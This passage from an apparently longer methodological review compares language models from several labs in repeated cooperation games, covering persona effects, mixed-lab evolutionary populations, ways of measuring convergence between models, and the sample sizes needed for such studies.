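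The extension's significance tests support the same conclusion. In balanced populations with the Default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from Claude, GPT and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its gap with Flash was nearly as large as the other two. No other pair differed significantly. The extension acknowledges that the gap between the two Google models is evidence against treating the provider as a cause.

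### Populations that mix the labs

Every population described so far contained strategies from only one model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini compete in one population. They used three group games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally.
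- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, unless they take too much.

Players see how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones. Each model wrote 512 strategies per game for each of two attitudes, Collective and Selfish, with four synonyms for each attitude so that the result wouldn't depend on one word.

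The researchers first ran every strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player, seven-round version of the game. The resulting cooperation rates, like Pal and colleagues' vectors, don't depend on which opponents a model met.

| Model | Public goods, Collective / Selfish | Collective risk, Collective / Selfish | Common pool, Collective / Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
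| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

All three models followed the instruction in all three games, but Gemini had the smallest persona effect each time (0.25, 0.48 and 0.21). In Han and colleagues' interrogation game, where models chose move by move, the same Gemini model had a much larger persona effect than Claude Haiku 4.5. The games differ, so the method may not explain the different results, but the ranking of labs by how strongly their models respond to a persona is not the same in both studies.

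These rates also depend heavily on the last round, because the number of possible histories grows fourfold each round and 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to round 7. Selfish strategies from all three labs nearly always defected in that round. Of the Collective strategies, only Gemini's often defected then, in the public goods and common pool games. This fits Affonso's finding that larger Gemini models stopped cooperating in an announced final round.

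For the mixed population, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users play in groups of 4 or 64, and then each one compares scores with a randomly chosen user and may copy that user's model and attitude. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^−(other's score − own score)).

A user therefore copies an equally successful user half the time, and the largest possible difference in success raises this only to 73%. Small random changes keep every combination available. The table shows the population averaged over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total score the game allows and 100% at the highest.

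| Game and group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Users with Collective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% | 18% | 57% |
| Common pool, 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 56% | 91% |
| Public goods, 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool, 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 19% | 15% |

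No lab's model wins in every game and group size. Gemini takes over the common pool game in small groups, and GPT takes over the public goods game in large ones. GPT-5.4 Mini looked like the most cooperative model in the May extension, yet here its Selfish strategies make up 65% of the population in the large public goods game and 80% in the large collective risk game. In groups made up mostly of its own Selfish strategies, GPT earned close to the minimum in the public goods game. In a mixed population, the same strategies spread because they benefit from other models' contributions without contributing themselves.

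Cooperation collapsed in larger groups in all three games, partly because of how the games work. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of Collective players by chance, and others copy these players because they score highly.

### When the partner changes every round

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played each other move by move in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The models had no persona, but the prompt told them to maximise their own points. In the repeated version, players kept the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds. In two other versions, players got new partners every round. In one, they saw their new partners' recent moves, and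 in the other, they also saw what those partners' earlier partners had done.

The scores below are points, scaled so that each player gets 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate.

| Model | One round | Same partners | New partners, short record | New partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
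| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Repetition was much less effective for every model once the partners changed. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning went from the highest score to the lowest, and Qwen went from second-lowest to highest. Each score in the second and third columns has an uncertainty of 0.12 to 0.18, so the order of the models is unreliable, though Gemini's fall is large.

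In theory, a record of past behavior can sustain cooperation among strangers, because a player who defects today gets worse treatment from tomorrow's partner. But the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected. The fuller record, unlike the short one, can show whether a defection was exploitation or a deserved punishment, but the models scored lower with it.

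These scores measure success, not cooperativeness. GPT-4o scored below zero in the one-round games because it was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of them, and the others exploited it.

Tewolde and colleagues also let better-scoring models replace others in the population. When players kept the same partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, the opposite of what happened in the groups of 64. A player who keeps the same one or two partners can punish a defector directly, while withholding a contribution in an anonymous group of 64 punishes everyone.

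### How a partner's play changes a model's cooperation rate

In self-play, a model faces only its own way of responding. The May extension shows how much a partner's play can change a model's cooperation rate. The table uses the Default prompt and no noise.

| Model | Cooperative strategies against each other | Cooperative strategies against aggressive ones | Aggressive strategies against cooperative ones | Aggressive strategies against each other |
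|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 29.8% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 63.0% | 62.9% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

When they play one another, the four models' cooperative strategies are practically indistinguishable. Against aggressive strategies, their cooperation rates range from 3% to 63%, but this difference comes almost entirely from the aggressors they faced. In every row, the cooperative strategies cooperated just 0.1 percentage points more often than their opponents. That is one extra round in 1,000, which is what Tit-for-Tat's cooperative first move would produce. The difference therefore does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro writes far more forgiving cooperators than GPT-5.4 Mini.

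Cooperative strategies can also influence aggressive ones. Claude's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, but they cooperated in 30% of rounds against cooperative strategies that retaliated and then resumed cooperating.

If Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative strategies kept mirroring their opponents, their cooperation rate would fall from 63% to about 3% against GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, even though the strategies hadn't changed. The extension didn't test this because it never paired strategies from different labs.

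## Measuring whether models have become more alike

When a cooperative persona brings two models to the same cooperation rate, they may still play quite differently. An experimenter can check whether models play alike in at least three ways:

- compare their cooperation rates
- compare their memory-one vectors, the five probabilities of cooperating in each situation
- have them play the same set of opponents and compare how often they cooperate with each one

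By any of these tests, models have converged if the difference between them is smaller under the shared instruction than at baseline. The tests can give different results for the same pair of models.

### How the tests disagree

In Pal and colleagues' baseline experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both cooperated in every round of their live games, but Claude's vector matches Forgiver and GPT-4o's matches Grim Trigger. Playing both models against the same opponents would reveal this difference only if at least one opponent defected.

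Two models can also have different vectors and play identically. Under "Maximize your own number of points", Claude never cooperated, while GPT-4o cooperated in 15 of 50 trials after mutual cooperation. But GPT-4o defected in the first round and after every outcome in which it had defected itself. With that vector it would never cooperate in a game, so it would never reach mutual cooperation and the 15 answers could not affect its play. Gemini's 12 cooperative answers in the same situation could not affect its play either, for the same reason.

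Finally, a memory-one vector can hide differences that depend on earlier rounds. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both defected in all 50 trials when the prompt said that the other agent had just exploited them. When the prompt described two rounds, GPT-4o still always defected after being exploited, but GPT-5 would cooperate if it had exploited the other agent in the round before that.

Having models play the same opponents comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it doesn't show how the models would play against opponents outside the set. The vector covers every possible last round, including ones the model would never reach. Using both is sensible, and equal cooperation rates alone are weak evidence that models play alike.

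### The distance between two vectors

A simple way to compare two vectors is to average the absolute differences between their five entries. The result is 0 if the models answer identically and 1 if they always give opposite answers.

At baseline, for example, Claude and Llama 3.3 70B agree in the first round and after mutual cooperation. They differ by 0.26 after being exploited, 0.02 after exploiting the other agent and 0.44 after mutual defection. The distance is

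(0.26 + 0.02 + 0.44) / 5 = 0.14.

Under "Maximize your own number of points", Claude always defects and Llama plays Grim Trigger. Their cooperation rates differ by 1 in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and by 0 in the other three situations, so the distance rises to 2/5 = 0.40. Under "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", the models differ only in Llama's 11 cooperative answers in the first round, and the distance falls to 0.04.

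The next table applies the same calculation to all of Pal and colleagues' published counts. The first column of numbers gives the average distance across the ten possible pairs of models. The last column gives the pairs' average difference in a single entry, cooperation after being exploited.

| Added sentence | All ten pairs | Claude and Llama | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | After being exploited only, all ten pairs |
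|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "Exploit the other agent …" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| "Think about winning" | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "Play like a pro" | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
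| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| "Be a saint" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Seven of the nine sentences made the five models more alike on average, and two made them less alike. A particular pair can still move in the opposite direction from the average. "Try to get more points than the other agent" lowered the average distance between models from 0.26 to 0.16 because four models switched to defection, but it nearly tripled the distance between Claude and Llama.

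The two OpenAI models, the only pair from the same lab, were not especially similar. At baseline they were 0.31 apart, compared with an average of 0.25 for the nine pairs from different labs. Over all ten prompts, the figures were 0.18 and 0.16.

Very small distances mean little. If a model's true probability of cooperating in some situation is 0.5, two independent sets of 50 trials will differ by about 0.08 on average in that entry, which adds 0.016 to the distance. So two measurements of the same model could be 0.01 or 0.02 apart.

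The distance also doesn't show what kind of difference separates two models. Han and colleagues split the four entries that depend on the previous round into an average level and three contrasts:

- Reciprocity is how much more a player cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected.
- Persistence is how much more it cooperates after its own cooperation than after its own defection.
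- Matching is how much more it cooperates after both players made the same move than after they made different ones.

In Pal and colleagues' baseline, Claude and GPT-4o have the same reciprocity (0.5) and matching (0.5), but Claude's persistence is −0.5 and GPT-4o's is +0.5. Both models respond equally strongly to what their partner did, but Claude is more likely to cooperate after its own defections, and GPT-4o after its own cooperation. A study that measured only reciprocity would have missed this difference.

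### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a factor is its average effect, and two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The difference is easiest to see with two models and two personas. The rates below, from Han and colleagues' results for the larger penalties, give one such comparison for Claude and Gemini and another for Claude and Qwen.

| Model | "You are cooperative." | "You are selfish" | Average |
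|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 32% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8% | 76% | 42% |

Claude and Gemini differ in how much they cooperate, and persona affects cooperation in both, but there is almost no interaction between model and persona. Gemini's cooperation rate was on average 33 percentage points higher than Claude's, and the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 20 points in Claude and 22 in Gemini. The gap between the models was 34 points under the cooperative persona and 32 under the other.

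Claude and Qwen have the same average cooperation across the two personas, so there is no main effect of the model. But the interaction is very large, since the cooperative persona raised Claude's cooperation by 20 points and lowered Qwen's by 68. The gap between them is 44 points under both personas, with Claude ahead under the cooperative one and Qwen ahead under the other. An experimenter who looked only at the size of the gap would think that the persona had no effect.

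Convergence is an interaction between model and instruction, because it means that the gap between models depends on the instruction. But a statistically significant interaction could also mean that the models moved further apart or swapped places, so a paper that reports one still has to show the gaps, including the gap at baseline.

### Floors and ceilings

Cooperation rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a shift that pushes all models toward one of these limits can shrink the gap between them and look like convergence. Suppose one model cooperates 90% of the time at baseline and another 60%, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If an instruction divides both models' odds of cooperating by 100, their rates fall to 8.3% and 1.5%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 7. The first model's odds are still six times the second's, as they were at baseline.

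Whether this counts as convergence depends on the question. Someone who only needs both models to defect rarely, or both to defect often, in this one setting may not care why their rates are close. But if the payoffs or the opponent change to make cooperation more attractive, the old difference may return. A study can check for this by making such a change on purpose, or by reporting the gap in both percentage points and odds.

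*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study of language models with assigned personas, reported a ceiling effect of this kind. With one version of the prompt, cooperation averaged 10% in a one-shot game. In a repeated game with the same presentation, first-round cooperation was 75% when the continuation probability was 0.10 and 100% when it was 0.90. The study concluded that, because of the ceiling, these results could not show how strongly cooperation depends on the chance of another round.

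The instruction "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" made the models disagree more about forgiveness, even though the average distance in the table fell from 0.26 to 0.11. The average fell because all five models cooperated in every trial in four of the five situations, so they did not differ there. In the fifth situation, where a model had just been exploited, the average difference rose from 0.10 to 0.57. The largest possible value with five models is 0.60, which occurs when two always give one answer and three always give the other.

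### What separate studies found about forgiveness

If each lab's models kept a recognisable way of playing, different studies should find similar levels of forgiveness in the same lab's models. But the studies measure forgiveness differently. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it as the share of an opponent's defections that the player follows with cooperation in the next round, across a tournament's games. This is a natural definition, but the result depends on the opponents.

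The share of defections forgiven under Claude Sonnet 4's baseline vector, which matches Forgiver, depends on how the opponent plays. It is 0% if an otherwise cooperative opponent defects once and 50% if the opponent defects twice in a row. Over ten rounds against Always Defect, it is 44%, or four of the nine defections that allow a response.

The next table compares three studies. The tournament column comes from Payne and Alloui-Cros, who used models from three labs. The direct questions are Pal and colleagues' baseline, and the last column is Affonso's average over ten cooperation games. Cells with two figures give the cooperation rates after CD and after DD.

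| Developer | Tournament | Direct questions | Ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 63%, 40% | Claude Sonnet 4: 0%, 100% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 47%, 16% | GPT-4o: 0%, 0% | GPT-4o mini: 18% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 9%, 15% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0%, 42% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 11% |
| Meta | Not included | Llama 3.3 70B: 26%, 56% | Llama 3.3 70B: 22% |

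Some of these results agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave between 9% and 15% of the time in both studies that included it, and GPT-4o mini was more forgiving in both. This is the best evidence here for a strategic signature. But the signature seems to belong to these two models and not to their developers, because Google's larger model was more forgiving than OpenAI's when Pal and colleagues asked about mutual defection.

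For Anthropic, the figures run from 0% to 100%, and the three studies used three different Claude models. The rates vary less within Affonso's experiment. The six Claude models forgave between 3.7% and 8.8% of defections, Google's six between 0.3% and 11.1%, and OpenAI's eight between 1.0% and 18.3%. The Claude models were the most consistent, but many models from the other two labs had rates in the same range, so you couldn't identify a model's lab from a forgiveness rate of 5%.

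Llama 3.3 70B is the oddest case because its response to cooperation differs so much between the two studies. When the other agent had just cooperated, it cooperated 99% of the time in Pal and colleagues' experiment but only 14.3% of the time in Affonso's. The results after defection were closer. It cooperated after about a fifth of defections in Affonso's games and after a quarter to a half of them in Pal and colleagues' questions.

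The protocols differ in many ways, including the games, the temperature and the amount of history. Another possible cause is how the moves were labelled. Affonso's supplement suggests that the letter for cooperation could change between rounds of a game, whereas Pal and colleagues used the same letter throughout. If the letter did change, a model that copied letters from the history without checking the payoffs would seem to respond almost at random.

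The prompt's wording can also change how forgiving a model is, even when the version stays the same. According to Pal and colleagues' review of earlier work, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was willing to cooperate again after a defection only if the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. They also found that it defected in every round when the prompt stated even a small probability of the game ending. GPT-4o, a later model from the same lab, cooperated in the first round at every ending probability that Pal and colleagues tried.

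To show that a lab has a lasting signature, a study would therefore have to test several of the lab's models with the same prompts and opponents, and find the same pattern in their successors. None of these studies did both.

### How many games it takes

Suppose that an experimenter wants to find out whether two models' cooperation rates differ by ten percentage points. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of games each model must play is approximately

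n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the cooperation rate from one game to the next. In Affonso's data, σ was around 35 points for many of the models. With Δ = 10, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 1,225 / 100, or about 192 games per model.

The sample size should be counted in games rather than rounds, because the rounds of a game aren't independent. A Grim Trigger player whose opponent defects in round 1 will defect in the next nine rounds, and those nine moves all result from one event. With a standard deviation of 35 points, a ten-round game contains about as much information as two independent rounds. If every round were an independent coin toss with a 50% chance of cooperation, the same formula would require 392 rounds, or only 39 ten-round games. Counting rounds this way would make the experiment look five times as large as it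 is.

In self-play, the two players' moves also depend on each other, so a game between two copies counts as one observation. Han and colleagues dealt with both problems by resampling whole games to calculate their confidence intervals.

The figure of 192 is only a guide, because Affonso's standard deviations combine ten different games and many opponents, and a model playing one script repeatedly would probably vary less. But many published comparisons use far fewer games. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* ran 30 games per condition, which with the same standard deviation would reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. Affonso's larger models played 56 to 90 cooperation games each, enough to detect differences of 15 to 19 points.

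Testing for convergence takes more games because it compares two gaps, each with its own error. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap between two models requires about 384 games for each model in each condition, or roughly 1,540 in total.

The sample size for claims about labs is the number of models, so running more games doesn't help. The eight OpenAI models in Affonso's study had cooperation rates with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. If another lab's models varied as much, detecting a ten-point difference between the two labs' averages would take about 68 models from each lab. Comparing models of similar size and age would reduce the variation, but probably not enough to conclude much from one or two models per lab.

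### An experiment that would settle more of the question

A better experiment could test 12 models, with a small, a medium and a large one from each of four labs. Each model would play under four conditions:

- no persona
- neutral text about as long as the personas
- a cooperative persona
- a selfish persona

The neutral text matters because any extra sentence might change how a model plays. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* includes a test that kept the payoffs fixed but swapped the names "Cooperate" and "Defect". Adding any persona reversed the choice made without one. It is unclear whether the personas' meaning caused this, because the study had no meaningless text of matching length, punctuation and position for comparison.

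The experimenter would write each persona and the neutral text in four wordings, using more than one layout. Each model would play 400 games in each condition, 80 against each of five scripts: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, one that defects once, and one that defects twice in a row. Models can differ in how forgiving they are toward these opponents. With ten rounds per game, the experiment would produce 19,200 games and 192,000 decisions, slightly fewer than Han and colleagues collected.

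The models would also play each other and copies of themselves. Twelve models make 78 pairings, and 20 games per pairing in each condition would add 6,240 games. The experimenter would also ask each model for its move after every possible history of one or two rounds, so that all three tests of convergence could use the same prompts.

The cost shouldn't be prohibitive. Affonso spent $1,950 on his entire dataset, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in it, cost about 15 cents per game. At that price for all 12 models, the games would cost just under $5,000 in total, although models that reason at length could cost more.

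Before running the experiment, the experimenter should state what would count as convergence. A reasonable rule is that the gaps between models must be smaller under the persona than under both controls, on all three tests and in every wording, and not only where the rates are near 0% or 100%. It would be evidence of a lab's signature if its models were closer to each other than to other labs' models, whatever the persona. With three models per lab, the experiment could only detect very large differences between labs, so it would be a much better test of the effect of personas than of the effect of labs.

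The last step is to repeat the experiment on the next generation of models, with the same prompts and scripts, to see whether the patterns found in the first set persist. The experimenter should run the old models again at the same time, if their developers still offer them, because a change in the interface or settings could otherwise look like a change between generations.
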